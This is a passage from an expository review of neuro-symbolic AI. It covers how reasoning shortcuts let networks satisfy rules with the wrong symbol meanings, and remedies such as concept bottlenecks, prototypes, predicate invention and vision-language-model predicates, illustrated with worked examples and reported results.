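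Connecting all the groups through shared rules may not solve the problem. Suppose there are three groups, A, B and C, where B is one more than A, C is one more than B, and counting restarts at 0 after 2. The intended solution is A = 0, B = 1, C = 2, but the rules also allow 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1. Swapping any two digits breaks a rule, so an engineer who tested only swaps would wrongly conclude that the meanings were fixed. Takemura and colleagues prove that passing the swap test is necessary for a unique solution, but this example shows that it isn't sufficient.

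The reliable way to check whether rules fix the meaning of their symbols is to search for a second solution that satisfies all the rules. Takemura and colleagues do this with a logic solver. They prove that the problem is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large set of rules. But on eight tasks from rsbench, a collection for studying reasoning shortcuts, each search took less than a second.

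Two of the four tasks about digits had no shortcuts if every meaning had to be used exactly once. For addition with only even or only odd pairs, this requirement reduced the number of shortcuts from 35 to one. Two tasks about coloured shapes still had thousands, and two driving tasks had at least 10,000, the count at which the search stopped. However, for the shape and driving tasks, Takemura and colleagues represented the training data with two to eight artificial examples. A full training set might rule out many of these shortcuts, so these counts do not estimate how many a real system would have.

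An engineer can run this check before training anything, and it doesn't depend on how well the network learns. But it requires explicit rules and a list of the intended meanings, so an engineer can't apply it to a system that invents its own predicates.

### Reporting the uncertainty

If the training data fit several meanings equally well, a system could at least report this. When the car sees a pedestrian, the labels only show that the correct combination is (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). Since the labels don't favour any of these, each should have a probability of 1/3. "Red light" and "pedestrian" then each have a probability of 2/3, but the car is still certain to stop, because all three combinations require it.

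Many neuro-symbolic systems can't express this, because they treat the symbols as independent. If two independent symbols each have a probability of 2/3, the probability that the car must stop is only 1 − (1/3 × 1/3) = 0.89. Training pushes this probability towards 1, which requires the probability of at least one symbol to approach 1 as well. Training therefore fixes a meaning that the data do not support. Marra and colleagues stress that independence is a design choice in particular models, and that other neuro-symbolic systems can represent symbols that depend on each other.

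One remedy, called BEARS, trains several concept extractors that all fit the labels but differ as much as possible, and then combines their outputs. Where the extractors disagree about a symbol, its meaning is probably not fixed. BEARS can reduce accuracy. When Bortolotti and colleagues applied a version of it to a model that learns its own rule, the label score for adding two digits fell from 91 to 76, although this task has no shortcuts.

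In *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026) derive a method that needs only one trained network. Let G be the set of all one-to-one relabellings that leave every label unchanged. The method averages the network's output over them:

p̄(c | x) = (1/|G|) × the sum of p(g⁻¹(c) | x) over all g in G

Here x is the image, c is a combination of concepts, p is the network's original probability for c, and g⁻¹ is the inverse of the relabelling g. In the driving task, G contains the six ways to rearrange the three "stop" combinations. Suppose the network assigns probability 1 to (1, 0) for an image of a pedestrian. Two of the six rearrangements leave (1, 0) unchanged, two turn it into (0, 1) and two turn it into (1, 1), so the average gives each combination a probability of 1/3.

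The averaging doesn't affect the labels, and it leaves a combination unchanged if no other combination could take its place. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf report that, on digit tasks with known shortcuts, the resulting probabilities were better calibrated (closer to how often the symbols were right) than those of an ensemble trained for diversity. The formula is exact only if the relabellings in G are true symmetries of the data. If the symmetry is only partial, they recommend an ensemble or a more flexible model of how the concepts depend on each other.

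However, the method treats correct and faulty networks alike. Even if the car's network had happened to learn what a pedestrian is, averaging would turn its correct answer into three equally likely ones. Users could see from the result that they shouldn't trust the "pedestrian" symbol, but the ambulance would still need a way to detect pedestrians.

### When richer rules and data are enough

Defenders of neuro-symbolic systems can reply that the driving example is unusually poor in information, with a single rule and only two possible labels. More rules, or more varied data, leave fewer solutions. A theorem that Marconato and colleagues review supports this reply. It states that every system that fits the labels perfectly has the intended meanings, provided that:

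- each image determines its true concepts, and these determine the label;
- no relabelling other than the intended one fits all the training labels;
- the system can't make a label more certain by dividing its belief between combinations that lead to different labels.

The last condition holds for systems that reason with probabilities, such as DeepProbLog. For systems that learn their rules, Bortolotti and colleagues prove a similar result, in which the concepts and the rule are correct up to harmless changes. In both cases, the hard part is ruling out every other solution.

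More data can remove the ambiguity if missing combinations caused it. In the incomplete addition task, where a network might read 4 as 5 and 8 as 7, adding the pair (4, 4) would be enough. Since 4 + 4 = 8, the network would have to read 4 correctly, and the pair (4, 8) would then require it to read 8 correctly too. But more data can't help when the task is to tell whether a sum is odd, because every possible pair of digits fits the shortcut.

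If a rule allows more than one reading of its symbols, the system needs another rule that uses the same concepts. Suppose a network learns both the sum and the product of two digits. If it reads 4 and 5 as x and y, then x + y = 9 and xy = 20, so it must either read them correctly or swap them. If the pair (4, 2) is added, with sum 6 and product 8, the network must read 4 as either 4 or 2. Only 4 fits both pairs, so the correct reading of all three digits is the only one left.

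Marconato and colleagues tested this combination of sums and products in 2023 on only three pairs of digits. With the Semantic Loss, training on sums alone gave a label score of 99.5 and a concept score of 0.0. Training on products alone gave 100 and 76.1, although the network never recognised one of the digits. Training on both gave 100 and 99.8. The other two systems also reached concept scores above 98 when trained on both tasks, so a suitable second rule can solve the problem without labels for the digits.

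A second rule helps less in the driving task. If training also includes the ambulance in emergencies, four of the 27 solutions remain. All four have the correct meaning for "pedestrian", but they differ in whether they predict "red light" when the image shows a pedestrian, either alone or with a red light. To settle this, we would need a further task in which only red lights matter. In an emergency, the correct decision is "stop" exactly when there is a pedestrian, so providing that label is equivalent to labelling pedestrians directly. In the arithmetic tasks, neither the sum nor the product directly gives the value of a digit.

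Takemura and colleagues also tried to repair their eight tasks automatically. Whenever their program found a second solution, it added a constraint that fixed the meaning of one of the network's outputs, then searched again. When outputs could share a meaning, the digit tasks needed one or two such constraints. One of the driving tasks needed 21, one for each of its outputs, so the repair worked only by specifying every output's meaning.

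## The case for imposing the match

People who believe that a match has to be imposed would begin by specifying what the symbols mean, which is where Takemura and colleagues' repair of the driving task ended. The rules and final labels leave this information out, so it has to come from somewhere else. People can label the concepts in every training image, label a few examples of each concept, or give the system named concepts from which to build new ones. They can also use a model that has already learned from text and images how people use words.

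### Labels for every concept

The standard design for the first method is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020. It works in two steps:

c = g(x)
y = f(c)

The concept encoder g turns an input x into a list c of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each named concept. The task predictor f computes the final label y from these numbers alone. For a picture of a tomato, g might output 0.9 for "red" and 0.8 for "round", and f would then predict "tomato". Every training image is labelled with its concepts as well as its final label, and training penalises errors in both. When the system is in use, a person can correct a wrong concept value and f will recalculate the final label.

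The bottleneck itself costs little accuracy. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, compared it with an ordinary network on pairs of coloured digits, celebrities' faces and photographs of birds. These are the accuracies in per cent. The concept score averages the accuracy on images with and without each concept, so guessing would score 50:

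| Dataset | Ordinary network: labels | Bottleneck: labels | Bottleneck: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.2 |
| Faces | 84.7 | 84.0 | 81.3 |
| Birds | 64.5 | 63.6 | 89.9 |

The main drawback is the labelling. With 21 concepts, as in the driving dataset, 10,000 scenes need 210,000 labels, and adding one concept means going through all 10,000 scenes again.

Labels also define a concept only as far as the training images separate it from other properties. Colamonaco and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "has stripes" that actually relies on the background or another texture. A user can't easily discover this, because the concept encoder is an ordinary network and the user sees only its output.

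### Labels for relations

A standard concept bottleneck processes one object at a time, so it cannot represent relational predicates. *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) extends the design to several objects. Its concepts can be predicates such as "X is the parent of Y", and the designers write a template that lists which concepts each answer may depend on. For example, "X is a grandparent of Y" may depend on "X is the parent of Z" and "Z is the parent of Y". The system tries everyone in the dataset as Z and keeps the highest result, so the answer is true if at least one Z fits.

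Barbiero and colleagues tested this on two simple problems. In one, the system sees the hand signs of two people playing rock-paper-scissors and has to work out whether a player wins, loses or draws. The concepts are the signs. In the other, it sees a tower of disks and has to judge whether each disk is in a proper place, using the concepts "X is larger than Y" and "X is directly on top of Y". The scores below measure how well a system ranks true cases above false ones, with 50 for guessing:

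| System | Rock-paper-scissors | Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| Relational bottleneck | 100 | 100 |
| Relational bottleneck that writes rules | 98.8 | 100 |
| The same, with five labels per predicate | 98.1 | 90.6 |

Five labelled examples of each predicate were nearly enough for hand signs, which are object-level concepts that exclude one another. Barbiero and colleagues found the relations between disks harder to learn from so few examples.

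Correct concepts aren't enough if a system can't relate them. In another test, the researchers added noise to the images until about half of the concepts were wrong, then corrected the concepts by hand. On the tower, the relational bottleneck's score rose from 50.1 to 100, while the standard bottleneck's score reached only 60.1.

Because the predicates are named and learned from labels, people can read the rules that the third system writes. Under one rule, a player wins by showing paper if another player shows rock. Concept supervision makes a contradictory rule easy to spot, but doesn't prevent the system from writing one. One of the printed rules for the tower requires disk X to be larger than disk Y and Y to be larger than X, which no tower can satisfy if "larger" has its ordinary meaning.

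### Leakage

Even a perfectly accurate concept can carry information beyond what its name describes. Researchers call this leakage, and it can occur whenever the task predictor receives numbers between 0 and 1 instead of true-or-false values.

Suppose the four kinds of object from the XOR example are equally common, and the final label is true only for red squares. The designers supplied labels for "red" but none for shape. An encoder that conveys only colour outputs 0.99 for every red object and 0.01 for every blue one. The task predictor then can't distinguish red squares from red L-shapes, so its accuracy can't exceed 75%.

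Training can do better if the encoder outputs 0.95 for red L-shapes and 0.99 for red squares. The task predictor then only needs to learn a cut-off of 0.97 to get every label right. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, the concept penalty for a red L-shape rises from 0.01 to 0.05, but the label penalty for every red object falls from 0.69 to almost zero. The encoder's rounded outputs still identify red objects without error, so its concept score remains perfect.

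The damage becomes apparent when someone uses the concept. A user who sees a red L-shape might set the value to 1 to confirm that it is red. Because 1 is above the cut-off, the network changes its correct answer and calls the object a red square.

Colamonaco and colleagues prevent this by rounding every concept to true or false before passing it to the task predictor. If the rounded value always matches the concept's label, it can't carry any other information. Any extra information has to appear as concept errors, which can be detected by testing on labelled images. But rounding also brings accuracy in the example back to 75% until someone adds the missing concept.

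Some designs avoid that loss by explicitly giving the task predictor extra information alongside the concepts. On the faces, the concept residual model, which is one such design, reached a label accuracy of 84.8%, compared with 84.0% for the standard bottleneck, but its concept score was lower, at 76.8% compared with 81.3%. When the predictor can use information other than the concepts, high label accuracy is only weak evidence that the model has learned them well.

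### A few labelled examples

Labelling every image may be unnecessary if a few examples can show the network what each symbol stands for. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, gave neuro-symbolic systems prototypes for this purpose. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, z. The prototype of a concept, p_c, is the average list for its labelled examples. The probability that a new image shows concept c depends on how close z is to each prototype:

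P(c) = exp(−‖z − p_c‖²) / (the sum of exp(−‖z − p_k‖²) over all competing concepts k)

If the squared distances to two prototypes are 1 and 3, the nearer concept gets a probability of 0.88.

The labelled examples influence training on the unlabelled images too. Andolfi and Giunchiglia illustrate this with a picture of a dog and rules that link dogs and cats to mammals, ducks to birds and sharks to fish. The picture lies closest to the dog prototype, so the error from the rules acts mostly on "dog", with a strength of about 2.0, compared with 0.3 on "cat" and almost none on "shark". In an ordinary network, the strength would be about 1.0 for all the animals, so the rules would not favour the one that the picture resembles.

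They tested prototypes on three tasks known for reasoning shortcuts: adding two digits after training on only even or only odd pairs, recognising patterns of coloured shapes, and judging the real driving scenes. The systems had 10 labelled examples for the digits, 9 for the shapes and 126 for driving. For comparison, Andolfi and Giunchiglia pretrained ordinary networks on the same examples, with more than 150 altered copies added for digits and shapes. The F1 scores for concepts, out of 100, were:

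| Task and system | Final labels only | Pretraining on the examples | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, DeepProbLog | 4 | 55 | 96 |
| Digits, Semantic Loss | 4 | 42 | 98 |
| Digits, Logic Tensor Networks | 5 | 39 | 95 |
| Shapes, DeepProbLog | 25 | 91 | 94 |
| Shapes, Semantic Loss | 20 | 90 | 92 |
| Shapes, Logic Tensor Networks | 22 | 90 | 90 |
| Driving, DeepProbLog | 8 | 5 | 16 |

On the digits, therefore, ten labels achieved what thousands of sums had not. On the shapes, pretraining did almost as well as prototypes, so the gain came mainly from having labelled examples. Andolfi and Giunchiglia say this is because the shapes are so uniform, with one red triangle looking much like another.

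Which concepts have labels also matters. When the researchers instead labelled every image of a 4 or a 9 and no other digits, the concept scores were only 1, 22 and 12 for the three systems. With prototypes, too, DeepProbLog's score on the shapes fell from 94 to 65 when one concept had no example, and to 42 when two had none.

The driving result is the least encouraging. Prototypes doubled the score but only to 16, even with more than ten times as many labelled images as for the digits. Marconato and colleagues reached a much higher score with concept labels, but their system also scored higher without them, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one label per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as labelling every image in which the concept appears, provided that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype. This assumption is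 plausible for handwritten sevens but much less so for the various reasons a car might have to stop, which is a likely explanation for the low score.

### How reliable is one example?

The success on digits also depends on luck in training. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) reran the version with the Semantic Loss from ten random starting points. It averaged 85.4% accuracy on individual digits, with a standard deviation of 17.2 points, whereas Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98% and a deviation of 1 point. Galván-López and colleagues attribute the spread to runs that still fell into shortcuts.

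Their own method also starts from one labelled example per concept, but it lists symbol combinations that the rules allow, scores them by how well they fit the prototypes, and trains the network towards the best ones. Suppose the digits in two images sum to 10. The first looks like a 4 (probability 0.6) or a 9 (0.3), and the second like a 6 (0.5) or a 1 (0.1). The pair (4, 6) scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the pair (9, 1) scores 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. If these are the only candidates, the network learns to classify the first image as a 4 with probability 0.30/0.33 = 0.91, whereas the prototypes alone made 4 only twice as likely as 9.

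This raised average digit accuracy to 96.4% and reduced the deviation to 6.3 points. An earlier method that searched the allowed combinations without labelled examples identified only 27.3% of the digits. On small Sudoku boards filled with handwritten digits, it told valid boards from invalid ones 75.8% of the time but read only 31.8% of the digits correctly. A valid Sudoku board stays valid if all the 1s and 2s swap places, so the rules can't be used to tell which is which.

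In another Sudoku test, the researchers scored candidates without the prototypes. Accuracy on digits fell from 98.6% to 90.0%, but accuracy on whole boards fell from 89.8% to 59.9%, not far above guessing. A board has 16 cells. If errors are independent, a system that reads 98.6% of digits correctly gets all 16 right 80% of the time, while one that reads 90% correctly does so 18% of the time. A concept score that looks high can therefore be too low for rules that combine many symbols.

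### Prototypes that people can inspect

Colamonaco and colleagues use prototypes for a different purpose, to let people check what their system learned from the concept labels it has throughout training. The system cuts an image into parts, such as a person's hair or a single digit. It then matches each part to the most similar learned prototype and gives the part that prototype's concepts. A table shows every prototype as a picture beside its concepts, for example a small sphere beside "small, cyan, sphere, metal". If only two pictures in the table have the concept "red", the system's definition of "red" is "looks like the first picture or looks like the second".

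To keep hidden information out, the system recalculates each prototype's numbers from its picture. Halfway through training, it also replaces each prototype with the most similar part of a real training image, so that people see something recognisable.

People can use the table to repair a concept. Colamonaco and colleagues deliberately put errors into the concept labels for coloured digits, and the system learned some prototypes labelled with the wrong digit. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. Such repairs would be slow in a large system, because more prototypes improve accuracy but leave more pictures to inspect. On the faces, the concept score was 78.5, nearly three points below the standard bottleneck's.

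The pictures can also be ambiguous. If the picture for "red" shows a red square, "looks like this picture" could refer to its colour, its shape or both. The network computes the similarity, and the table doesn't show which properties it uses. Several pictures of red objects with different shapes would make colour the more plausible reading, but only a test on new objects, such as blue squares, could confirm it.

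### New predicates from named ones

If a system already has reliable concepts for colour, shape and position, it can build others from them without further labels. Researchers call this predicate invention. Sha, Shindo and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Invention*, describe a system called NeSy-π that does this for images of objects on a table. A pretrained detector finds the objects and their colours and shapes, and a depth camera supplies their positions. The system begins with six predicates:

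- an object or group is in the image;
- it has a certain shape;
- it has a certain colour;
- the distance between two objects falls in a certain range;
- the direction from one to the other falls in a certain range;
- a row of objects has a certain slope.

NeSy-π combines these into candidate rules, such as "X is blue and Y is blue", and joins several rules with "or" to make a new predicate. One of its inventions looks like this:

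- inv_pred1(X, Y) is true if X is blue and Y is blue.
- inv_pred1(X, Y) is true if X is red and Y is red.

In a world with only these two colours, this means "X has the same colour as Y". The name is as uninformative as pix2rule's "predicate 6", but its definition uses only words people already understand.

A set of n rules can form 2ⁿ − n − 1 predicates, or more than a million for n = 20, so the system keeps only those with the best scores. A predicate's score is its average truth value on positive images multiplied by its average falsity on negative ones. When the task was to recognise three objects of the same colour and shape, the final rule scored 0.92, compared with 0.34 for a similar system that couldn't invent predicates. On arrangements of objects in the form of letters, the average score rose only from 0.86 to 0.91, but learning took about half as long.

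A readable predicate can still differ from the human concept. For the task "close", NeSy-π invented a predicate that is true if the distance between two objects falls in one of five neighbouring ranges, which Sha and colleagues give as 15% to 40% of the table's width, so two objects 10% of the width apart are not close. For the shape of a check mark, the system accepted four ranges of direction but left out one that lies between two of them, probably because of gaps in the training images. Anyone who reads the definitions can find these faults without running an experiment, unlike in pix2rule.

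This method can't distinguish two scenes that the starting predicates describe identically, because every predicate built from those predicates must give both scenes the same truth value. NeSy-π can't learn to tell cracked cubes from intact ones, because none of its six predicates detects cracks. A definition that lists colours also fails on colours outside the list. The predicate above is false for two green objects, whereas PrediNet's subtraction gives zero for any two objects with identical features, whatever their colour.

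Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention*, let an agent invent predicates while it explores. Their agent has to cross a grid that contains lava. When something happens that its rules did not predict, it looks for an explanation by filling in templates such as

P(X, Y) if Q(X, Z) and R(Z, Y)

where it can use known predicates for Q and R or invent new ones. When a rule predicts something that doesn't happen, the agent deletes the rule. After 23 steps, it had 43 rules, 28 of which defined invented predicates. It reached the goal on its second attempt, while a standard neural agent needed 129 attempts. The learned rules also worked on a larger grid without further training.

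Crespo-Fernández and colleagues interpret the invented predicates p2 and p5 as "moving" and "moving into lava". The agent uses p2 in both its rule about changing position and its rule about dying. The researchers support these readings with a picture of selected rules, but do not measure how well the predicates match the concepts. The definitions make such a check possible, but it becomes harder as predicates build on one another. If every definition refers to two others, a predicate five levels up expands into 32 basic conditions, well beyond the handful of interacting parts people can follow in their heads.

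The comparison with the neural agent also leaves out much of the human work. People wrote the basic predicates, assigned each one a type, and chose the templates. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues list learning the basic predicates as future work, but that would bring back the question of what those predicates mean.

### Predicates written in words

Some useful concepts are hard to build from colour, shape and position. Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *VisualPredicator*, give the example of a household robot that must detect whether a spatula is greasy and therefore hard to grip. Their robot gets such predicates from a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture.

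Each predicate is a short piece of computer code. The code for "Holding" works as follows:

1. Check the robot's hand. If it is open, return false.
2. Cut out the part of the camera image that contains the hand and the block.
3. Ask the vision-language model whether a statement such as "block 2 is held by the robot" is true of this picture, in which every object has a visible number.

Other predicates are defined by logic alone. "OnPlate" is true of a block that is directly on a plate, or directly on another block for which "OnPlate" is true. This definition works for a stack of any height, but errors in the basic predicates accumulate. If "directly on" is correct 95% of the time and errors are independent, the three facts needed for a stack of three blocks are all correct only 86% of the time.

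The vision-language model also proposes the predicates. It writes code to distinguish situations in which an action succeeded from those in which it failed, or describes what changed between pictures taken before and after an action. It can also extend predicates that the robot already has. Liang and colleagues report that these proposals "typically have low precision", since many are neither useful nor sensible. A search therefore selects a small set that best predicts when actions will succeed. An earlier selection method needed around 50 expert demonstrations, whereas this robot learns from its own attempts, including failed ones.

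No one has to label concepts for this system, although people provide its basic skills, such as picking up and placing objects. It also depends on a large pretrained model, which Crespo-Fernández and colleagues consider a drawback for systems that must work offline or with little computing power.

In the planning system with predicates such as P2_1, people had to infer each predicate's meaning from its role in a plan. The predicates in Liang and colleagues' robot have names from the start, but they are still selected for usefulness rather than for having correct names. Suppose the model proposes "the jug is in the coffee machine" to predict when brewing will work. If the jug is never beside the machine during training, a predicate that responds to any jug near the machine will predict success equally well. Pairs of pictures that differ only in whether the jug is inside would show which of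 the two the predicate detects.

The vision-language model can also be wrong about simple questions. When the robot's arm hides the handle of a jug, a picture may not show whether the robot is holding it. Liang and colleagues therefore tell the model what the robot did last and show it the previous image. This makes the answers more accurate overall, but they then depend partly on the last action, which merely correlates with the concept of holding. If the robot has just picked up a jug and the jug slips out of its hand unseen, the last action wrongly suggests that the robot is still holding it.

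Still, some of the wording affects how the predicate works, unlike in the systems McDermott mocked. Renaming the function "Holding" would change nothing, just as renaming "pedestrian" would have changed nothing in the driving rules, but the question inside the function is an input to the vision-language model. If we replaced "held" with "G0034" in that question, the predicate would stop working. Its meaning comes from how the model responds to the word "held", so whether it matches the human concept depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Imposing a match this way works only to the extent that the right concept has already emerged in the model.
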